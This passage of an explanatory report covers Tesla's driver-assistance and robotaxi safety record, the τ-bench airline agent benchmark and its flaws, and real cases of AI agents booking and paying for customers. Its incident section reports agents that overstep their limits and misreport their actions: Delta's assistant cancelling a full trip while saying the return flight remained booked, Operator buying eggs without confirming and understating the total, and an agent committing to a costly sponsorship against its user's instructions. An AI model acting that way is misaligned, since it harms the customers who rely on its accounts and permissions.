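Many drivers in these crashes failed to respond to hazards in plain view, but NHTSA studied only crashes, so the figures don't measure how often drivers stepped in successfully. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers engaged left a "critical safety gap" between what people expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot and strengthened the warnings.

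Tesla's own data on FSD are more encouraging. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver about inattention. Drivers using FSD on highways showed 67% fewer signs of fatigue than people driving Teslas by hand. In tests with Tesla's engineering vehicles in Europe, more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed into another lane. None of these figures measures how quickly drivers react when the software makes a mistake, and camera footage of where drivers are looking doesn't show whether they are ready to act.

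Tesla has also asked European regulators to let FSD begin manoeuvres even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that one version of FSD allows texting in some situations, according to EVMagz. Allowing texting is hard to reconcile with making the driver responsible for noticing hazards.

### Mistakes that leave little time

Even an attentive driver can react too late if the software does something unexpected. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating FSD for running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December there were 80 reports, according to EVMagz.

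Some of the cars seem to have stopped correctly at a red light and then driven off while it was still red. A car accelerating gently at 2 m/s² moves four metres in the two seconds or so that a driver might need to react to something so unexpected. NHTSA is therefore asking whether such moves prevent drivers from supervising at all. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. Cars with the same software tend to repeat the same mistake in the same place, as Waymo's did in work zones.

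Another investigation concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which can impair the cameras that FSD relies on. Tesla's cars have software meant to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency, but its own analysis concluded that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

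NHTSA also found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had kept the company from identifying crashes consistently. This weakens the case for learning from a large fleet, since a company can't train on failures it doesn't find.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). It is also examining six more incidents (NHTSA, 2026). In July it wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In the same letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars' driving systems in 2021.

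Drivers can also make things worse by intervening. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that the driver in a separate fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### Taking the person out of the car

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the service's early record. Electrek notes that no data show how often the monitors prevented crashes, so the miles driven with them aboard are weak evidence of how the software would have done alone.

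Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without them by July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and a million by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives a total of 3.1 million by 18 October. Of these, 2.1 million were in Austin, 608,000 in Dallas, 226,000 in Houston and the rest in Orlando, Tampa and Miami. Tesla's total excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where its taxis still need a safety driver (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Robotaxi Tesla*).

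On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised miles. In late October the driverless total was growing by about half a million miles a week. At that pace it would have reached about 6.5 million by 2 December, so either growth sped up considerably or the 10 million includes miles that weren't driverless.

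Passengers cannot take over the driving in some of the newer taxis. On 3 September 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Rides began in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs on launch day, according to the agency's own document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* dates it to the following day. The audit examines how Tesla certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards, many of which assume a human driver. It doesn't test how well the car drives. Tesla had not applied for the exemption that lets a company deploy up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told reporters that no reasonable reading of the standards would allow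 the Cybercab, according to International Business Times Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*.

In October the agency also began considering a petition about Tesla's taxis allegedly speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes.

### Why Tesla's crash figures are hard to compare

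Over the 3.1 million driverless miles, Tesla reports no injuries, no opened airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes in which airbags opened, and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Taken at face value, the injury figures would show with 95% confidence that Tesla's injury crash rate is at most a third of the human rate. The pedestrian and cyclist figures show almost nothing, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 59% chance of hitting none.

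The injury count, however, includes only crashes in which Tesla's car made first contact. Tesla says it leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a stationary robotaxi, and someone went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. In about 72 of the 78 Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, someone else ran into the Waymo, so Tesla's rule would probably exclude most of them.

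| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Published driverless miles | 3.1 million, to 18 October 2026 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Injury crashes counted | Those in which its car made first contact | Those in which anything touched its car, unless it was legally parked |
| People helping remotely | Can drive the car | Advise the software |

Tesla and Waymo report crashes under the same federal rules, but the reports include very minor bumps. In the critical newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes through September 2026. Of these, 24 happened without a monitor, over nearly two million driverless miles, which is one crash per 83,000 miles. Electrek's count for Waymo in late 2025 works out to one per 98,600 miles. At that rate, Tesla would have had about 20 driverless crashes instead of 24, so the difference could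 easily be chance.

Nine of the driverless crashes came in August and six in September, up from three per month earlier in the summer. Motorhead argues that Tesla's record is therefore getting worse, but the fleet was also growing quickly. By Tesla's mileage totals, the cars crashed roughly once per 50,000 miles up to the end of July and once per 100,000 miles in August and September. There were too few crashes to prove an improvement, but these rates don't support the claim that the driverless cars are becoming more dangerous.

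Most of the cars were also moving slowly before they crashed, with a median speed of 1 mph across the 43 reports (AutoGuide, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, 2026) and a maximum of 29 mph (UA.News, *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, 2026). None of the crashes happened on a highway, because Tesla limits the service to certain areas with slower streets.

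Five of the crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Remote driving gets a stuck car moving again, but neither the crashes nor the safe miles under a remote driver are evidence of how well the software drives.

Outsiders have also struggled to find out what happened in some crashes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding the written accounts of its crashes as confidential business information. Later reports on driverless crashes describe the events, but Tesla has withheld the accounts of four September crashes involving Cybercab test cars with drivers. Two of those crashes injured someone.

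### The case for Tesla's route

Tesla argues that regulators should judge the software and the driver together, because the driver is part of the design. Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. If FSD causes that reduction, supervised release is already preventing injuries, as Kalra and Groves hoped early release would.

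Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the route. Owners may switch FSD on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard, which would make the software look safer than it is. The company's comparison with the average American driver also uses crashes after which a vehicle needed towing as the closest match to Tesla's own major collisions, but a car can need towing after a milder crash. Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and software together, so it couldn't show how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

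Supporters also point to coverage and cost. Owners can use FSD in several countries, including the United States, China and Australia, while Waymo operates in 14 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Tesla's cars don't use lidar, and the company has begun offering the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Critics answer that leaving out lidar to save money is a safety risk. Waymo says cameras alone aren't enough, and the crashes in glare and fog are some evidence that it's right. Wider coverage also exposes FSD to more kinds of rare situations, which its drivers must then handle.

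The argument about faster learning is harder to settle. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's taxis took about 18 months, even if some of those miles were supervised. Tesla also expanded driverless service to six cities within nine months, which suggests that much of what the software learned from customers carried over, but it did so on slow streets with remote drivers available. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, we would expect only 0.07 fatal crashes in 3.1 million miles, so we can't yet tell from Tesla's driverless record how well 10 billion supervised miles have prepared the software for the rare situations that kill people.

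## Tests of AI agents that change and book flights

Developers can test AI agents much more cheaply than cars, because an agent that books flights can work on an invented reservations database where mistakes harm nobody. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind.

The airline part of τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") has 50 tasks. Its database holds 500 fictional customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities, and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools. Six of them change the database, for example by booking or cancelling, and the other seven look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a person. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer and follows instructions the agent can't see.

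The agent also gets a written policy. For example, customers can't change basic economy flights, free baggage depends on cabin and membership, and the agent must list the details and get a "yes" before changing anything. The software enforces only some of these rules. If an agent tries to cancel a ticket that isn't cancellable under the policy, the tool will cancel it.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. If any flight, bag or payment differs, the agent fails. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer particular facts, such as a price.

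### Booking one flight

In one task, a simulated customer named Mia Li wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May. She wants the cheapest flight that leaves at 11 am or later, and she will accept one stop. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250. If the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger one and put the rest on her card ending in 7447. She gives these details only if the agent asks for them.

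Yao and colleagues include a transcript of a successful attempt by GPT-4o. The agent asks the customer for her customer number and trip details, then looks up her profile, which shows that she is a gold member with two certificates and two credit cards. It finds two direct flights, at 1 am and 6 am, but she rejects both as too early. A second search finds four connections through Atlanta. Two of them leave after 11 am and cost $255 and $261, and she picks the cheaper one. The agent works out that a gold member in economy gets three free bags, and tells her that the airline accepts only one certificate per booking. It proposes taking $250 from the certificate and charging $5 to a credit card, and books the flight after she agrees.

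The agent could have failed by charging $150 for the bags, booking the $261 connection or putting the $5 on her other card. The booking tool would not have caught the baggage mistake, because it charges for whatever number of bags the agent enters. GPT-4o, the highest-scoring of the 12 models in the 2024 paper, succeeded on only 35% of the airline tasks.

Checking only the final database is quick and objective, but it misses some errors. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that made the right change without asking for confirmation would pass. The check can also fail an agent for something the customer accepted. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes an agent that correctly found it couldn't change a customer's basic economy ticket, then offered a separate $54 flight from New York to Detroit. The customer said yes and the agent booked it, but the agent failed because the answer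 key contained no new booking. A real customer might have been glad of the offer, or might not have realised he was paying for two tickets.

### Succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same request correctly tomorrow. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

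C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has ten possible pairs of attempts, and both succeed in six of them, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task and its attempts are independent, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, called pass^8, is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is also 90%. For any average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

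| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

On τ-bench's retail tasks, which involve returning and exchanging goods, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 61% and a pass^8 just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o could do some tasks reliably, but on many others it would succeed on some tries and fail on others.

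Programmers often use the opposite measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code because a program can test several versions and keep one that works, but an airline can't do the same when it cancels a passenger's ticket.

### Errors over many steps

An agent also needs to complete every step of a task correctly. If each step has an independent 99% chance of going right, and any error ruins the task, an agent would complete 0.99^100, or 37%, of 100-step tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) studied 400 attempts at airline and retail tasks from a later version of τ-bench, which averaged 29.3 steps per attempt. At 99% per step, an agent would complete 74% of tasks that long. To complete 95% of them, it could make only about one error every 570 steps.

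Agents often do better than this because they can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent corrects 90% of its errors, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it corrects half, it completes 61%.

An agent can fix most booking mistakes until it changes the database. If it searches the wrong date, for example, it can search again. Mia Li's whole conversation involved only one change to the database. But some changes can't be undone. *CUEing User Simulators* describes an agent that changed an item in a shop order before correcting the delivery address. The first change locked the order, so the agent could no longer correct the address. Checking just before each change therefore prevents more harm than spreading the same number of checks across the conversation.

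A company could also have a second agent check the first. If the first makes a wrong booking 1% of the time and the checker misses 10% of wrong bookings, only one booking in 1,000 goes wrong, provided the two agents fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini found that kind of independence hard to show for backup programs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

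### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University asked whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests were 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times.

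The researchers then made the tasks messier. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations real people use. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or server error. They also renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules.

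| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts had the same result, similar actions and similar costs | Results varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy under rewording, faults and new formats, as a share of normal accuracy | Faults and new formats did little damage; rewording still hurt many models |
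| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its success | Calibration improved, but most models remained overconfident on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how much harm that could do | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Over about 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved only a little, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because agents have a limited set of actions on τ-bench, while GAIA tasks involve the open web.

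The way they score consistency explains some of the slow progress. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that improves from never succeeding to succeeding four times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36 in consistency, though customers would prefer it. The *Benchmark* page on the group's website, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists 13 agents tested on all 50 airline tasks. The least accurate agent, at 21%, has the highest consistency of results. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it gives no credit for failing every time.

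The good results on faults are also weaker evidence than they seem. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 10% of the injected faults would remain after these retries, so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a small part of the disruption that agents meet in use.

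An agent is well calibrated if, when it says it is 80% confident, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But a company deciding which bookings to send to a person needs the agent's confidence to be lower on bookings that will fail than on those that will succeed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating the two, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

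Serious violations were rare, and the most capable models from each company followed the rules best. However, GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken the rules, and it had solved only about a third of the airline tasks itself in 2024, so it may have misjudged some refunds. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on an AI judge among the study's limitations.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

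Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. They accept that perfect accuracy would make separate measurement unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time.

They also point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, such as bookings with more than one passenger, its developers can find the fault or send those bookings to a person, but they can't do either if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent may also do well on a test and then do poorly when customers word their requests differently.

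This answer is persuasive for an agent with 80% accuracy but less so for one with 99%, at least on consistency. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, so greater capability does eventually make results consistent. Accuracy on the test is still weak evidence of how an agent will handle requests that the test leaves out.

### Faults in the tests

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because researchers at Amazon had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and failed the 24 faulty ones would have scored 52% on the full set. The best agent on Princeton HAL's page for all 50 tasks scored 58.8%. The best agent on HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which covers only the 26 sound tasks, scored 83.1%.

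Other flaws raised the scores of bad agents. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks. Its pass^k would also be 38% for any *k*, since it does nothing every time. GPT-4o scored lower than that in 2024, with 35%, and so did GPT-5, with 30% on the same 50 tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). This suggests that their scores are a poor guide to what either model could do.

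A flaw in how τ-bench combined its results distorted scores even more. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that when an agent repeatedly gave an empty or garbled response, the software treated this as a technical problem and left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline attempts with empty responses, yet scored 93.3%. Counting those attempts as failures cut its score to 28.7%. Separately, HAL's staff removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

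Developers of later versions have tried to write better tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds a phone-support setting in which the customer also has tools. Reviewers ran each of its tasks in simulation and revised the instructions. Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several cards to use, so the agent could pick the one in the answer key only by chance. Manual review of the 580 initial tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, found that 101 needed correction.

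Researchers are also trying to automate these reviews. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, policy and answer key for each failed attempt, and asking them whether the agent or the task was at fault.

### Newer models

Yano and colleagues tested several models newer than those in the Princeton study. They translated the tasks into Japanese, replaced names and places with Japanese ones, and repaired the faulty tasks. They also ran many of the models on the English version with corrected scoring. The table shows averages over three attempts per task.

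| Model | 41 sound airline tasks, English | Same tasks, Japanese | All airline tasks, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% | 85.4% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's top English score of 95.1%, with six failures in 123 attempts, is well above the 83.1% on HAL's page, though the two tests use different tasks and software. Yano and colleagues don't report pass^k, but an average of 95.1% puts pass^8 between 67% and 95%, compared with 23% to 83% for the agent that scored 83.1%. The ranges overlap, so these averages can't prove that results have become more consistent, but only an unusual pattern of failures would mean they haven't.

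For structured work like changing flights, then, the Princeton finding of only small gains probably understates how much the newest models have improved. The rest of the finding is harder to update because Yano and colleagues didn't measure confidence, rule-breaking or the effect of faults. Their results suggest that how customers express themselves still affects agents' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost ten points lower when the same tasks were in Japanese instead of English, although some of the drop may be because the simulated customer seems to follow its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

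*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which a model must build an airline agent after interviewing a simulated manager who reveals the details of the policy only when asked. Each model built three agents, which were tested on 50 airline tasks from τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench. The study counted the lowest of the three scores on each task, a measure similar to pass^3. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 68%. Across all seven kinds of agent in the study, it elicited only 65% of the requirements, so some of its airline agents probably failed because they were missing a rule.

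### Failures too rare for the test

Even a perfect score on 26 tasks would provide little evidence about rare failures. If the tasks were a random sample of real requests, passing all 26 would show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails on fewer than about 11% of requests. If an agent mishandles a kind of request that makes up one in a thousand, a set of 26 has a 2.6% chance of including it, and running every task five times doesn't improve that chance.

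As with Waymo's freeway closures, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different bookings without a mistake. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid 61 cents per retail task, including the simulated customer, so 3,000 tasks at that price would have cost about $1,800.

Writing 3,000 correct tasks would be much harder. Yano and colleagues found that 10% of the tasks in τ-bench were faulty. At that rate, 300 of the 3,000 would have wrong or arbitrary answers, while an agent that failed once in 1,000 bookings would make about three real mistakes. The simulated customers would also make errors. Yano and colleagues had an AI judge sort GLM-5.2's 16 failures in 150 Japanese airline attempts, and it attributed seven to the agent, five to the simulated customer and four to the test itself.

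## AI agents that book and pay for real customers

In August 2026 Colleen McCarthy wanted to cancel the first half of a return trip from New York to Los Angeles and keep the flight home. Delta Air Lines' AI assistant, Concierge, told her that it had cancelled the outbound flight and that the return flight "remains booked". But the refund receipt listed both flights, and Delta had returned all 32,400 of her frequent-flyer miles and $11.20 in taxes. By her account, its staff then said that they couldn't restore the trip and that a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much.

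The story is based on McCarthy's posts and screenshots, which the travel blog View from the Wing reproduced without a comment from Delta. Gary Leff, who writes the blog, has a plausible explanation. An airline may hold the two flights of a return trip as one ticket with two coupons, and keeping only the second coupon can mean exchanging or reissuing the ticket at a new price. Leff thinks that Concierge sent a request to cancel the whole ticket, or that Delta's systems processed its request that way. The assistant then described what the customer had wanted without checking what had happened.

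If he's right, there were two faults, and checking the record afterwards would have fixed only the false message. To save the flight, the software had to work out the result of the change before making it, show McCarthy that result with any new price, and wait for her answer. The τ-bench test would have caught the mistake by checking the result against an answer key, but a real customer has only the assistant's word and perhaps a receipt.

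Delta's Concierge at first mostly answered questions. In 2026 the airline let it cancel trips and offer new flights during disruptions. That June, an executive said Delta would extend it from 5% of app users to all of them in July.

Human staff make similar mistakes. Leff recalls a Delta agent who voided a passenger's entire ticket, including the flight home, while adjusting it. More recently, a Virgin Atlantic agent cancelled a reader's business-class award booking without permission, and the airline eventually paid for a replacement. But a faulty program can repeat the same mistake across thousands of bookings, while a careless person damages one at a time. One passenger's case isn't enough to tell how often Delta's program damaged bookings.

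### A dozen eggs and a sponsorship in Davos

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to grocery sites where he had saved his credit cards, according to his account, reprinted in the NZ Herald. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, and moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got a notification on his phone that he had just bought something.

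The eggs cost $13.19. A tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database, but Operator told him it had spent $19.68.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, but this safeguard seems to have relied on the agent to recognise when it should ask. The company admitted that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards in Fowler's case. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case wasn't the only one. An OpenAI employee, Yash Kumar, told AARP during the same trial period that Operator could do a lot of things and "fails miserably" at a lot of others.

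In the case with the largest sum, the agent made no card payment. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent texted people connected with the event while he slept, negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland and, against Heyneman's instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

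Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend. The report appears to rest mainly on his account. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, recommends letting such a program draft emails freely but requiring it to ask before sending one. That would have prevented the agreement, provided Heyneman read the message before approving it.

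### When the airline moves a passenger first

American Airlines' rebooking software, AURA, acts for the airline. It predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight in advance, without their having to ask. Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, says that American introduced it in 2023 and credits it with cutting the average delay to a customer's final destination by 25%.

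The prediction can be wrong, because a late plane may make up time or the connecting flight may be late too. It was wrong in August 2026 for the columnist Marc Thiessen and the media consultant Beverly Hallberg, who both complained publicly. Hallberg got her original booking back by phone.

View from the Wing's *American Airlines Gives Away Your Seat If They Think You’ll Be Late* describes another passenger, who fared worse in May 2025. The passenger was flying to Dallas through Chicago when American emailed about a rebooking "due to a delay", although its app still showed the first flight as on time. The passenger reached the original connecting gate 20 minutes before boarding began, but the flight was full. The new route went through Moline, Illinois, and was due in Dallas at 5:45 pm instead of 11 am. A reader checked the first flight's tracking data and found that a one-hour estimated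 delay had appeared shortly before departure. If that estimate triggered the rebooking, the software gave away the seat because of a delay that never happened.

American told the passenger that it owed no compensation. Its position was that it had rebooked the passenger because of a delay, not refused to let them board. Federal rules entitle people bumped from an oversold flight to as much as $2,150, and Leff argues that this passenger qualified. View from the Wing's *American Airlines AI Gave Away Their Seats* describes passengers refused at a gate in 2026, but Leff is only guessing that the software was responsible in that case.

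One of Elliott's readers suggests booking the later flight as a backup and holding the original seat until boarding closes. This would protect anyone who arrives in time, but it would also remove much of the system's benefit to other passengers, because American gives the freed seats to people whose own flights are late or cancelled.

### Approving one flight at one price

In November 2026 four companies completed a flight booking using a process designed to keep an AI agent from buying anything its customer hadn't approved. According to The Paypers, an agent made by Booked AI found a live offer from a major airline through Travelport, which connects travel sellers with airlines. The customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation with the agent, and Mastercard's software linked that approval to the transaction.

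The agent then paid with a token, a substitute for the card number. The fourth company, Basis Theory, kept the number itself in a secure store, so the agent never saw it. The payment would not have gone through if the details had differed from what the customer approved, and buying anything else would have required a new approval. Travelport's systems and the airline's then issued the ticket, and the airline itself took the payment.

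Unlike Operator's confirmation rule, this check doesn't depend on the agent asking for confirmation. But it works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Fowler's agent used a card already saved in his Instacart account, and a token stored elsewhere wouldn't have prevented that. One successful booking also doesn't show how often the system fails.

Customers can add other protections, or already have them by law, but each leaves some mistakes uncovered.

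| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one purchase at one price | A different flight, a higher charge or a second purchase | A wrong flight that the customer approves; a wrong cancellation |
| Hidden card number | Theft or reuse of the card details | A wrong purchase made with the token |
| Spending limit | A large charge | Small wrong purchases; promises to pay later |
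| Refund window | The cost of a mistake noticed in time | Mistakes noticed later; flights that leave soon |
| Card dispute | The cost of a thief's purchase, or of goods that never arrive | A purchase that the seller delivered exactly as ordered |

The travel magazine AFAR gives the example of an agent that sends someone to LAN (Lansing, Michigan) instead of LAX (Los Angeles). If the customer glances at the code and approves the booking, the payment will match the approval. The customer may also be relying on the agent's description, which can be wrong. Operator's message to Fowler described a $13-a-month internet plan, but the page offered $13 off his current bill. Mastercard's check should catch a price that doesn't match, but it may miss a wrong statement about baggage or refunds.

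A limit of $50 per purchase would not have stopped the egg order. It would also have allowed twenty such orders, totaling $629, unless the customer had capped total spending too. A spending limit could have blocked a card payment for the Davos sponsorship, but not the message agreeing to it.

US airlines must let customers hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, provided they book directly at least a week before departure. A traveller who notices the mistaken "Lansing" after that may lose the fare. Refunds also take time. United Airlines' *Our United Customer Commitment* sets a target of seven business days for eligible refunds to credit cards.

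None of these protections would have helped McCarthy, because Delta's assistant took no money from her. It canceled her booking and returned her miles. An airline could offer a similar grace period for cancellations by holding the seats for a few minutes after sending the receipt. This would cost little unless the flight was about to leave.

Some researchers want to protect customers after a loss as well. Fortune (2026) reports that a group from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups has proposed an open standard for agents' transactions, modelled on escrow, insurance and clearing houses. In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed. Escrow suits an agent hired to produce a report better than one booking a flight, because the wrong ticket is still valid and arrives immediately.

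### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from booking flights for its customers. Its main reason was security, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Customers who share their login details may expose sensitive information, and an agent may make an unintended purchase, change an account or spend miles. United also said that agents could break federal rules. For example, a person must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

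United's new terms cover any software that searches, books or buys on its site with full or partial autonomy, even if a person approves each step, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. An agent needs written permission, and United hasn't given it to any. The ban also applies to travel agencies and booking sites. Customers may still research trips with AI as long as the tool doesn't access United's site or app.

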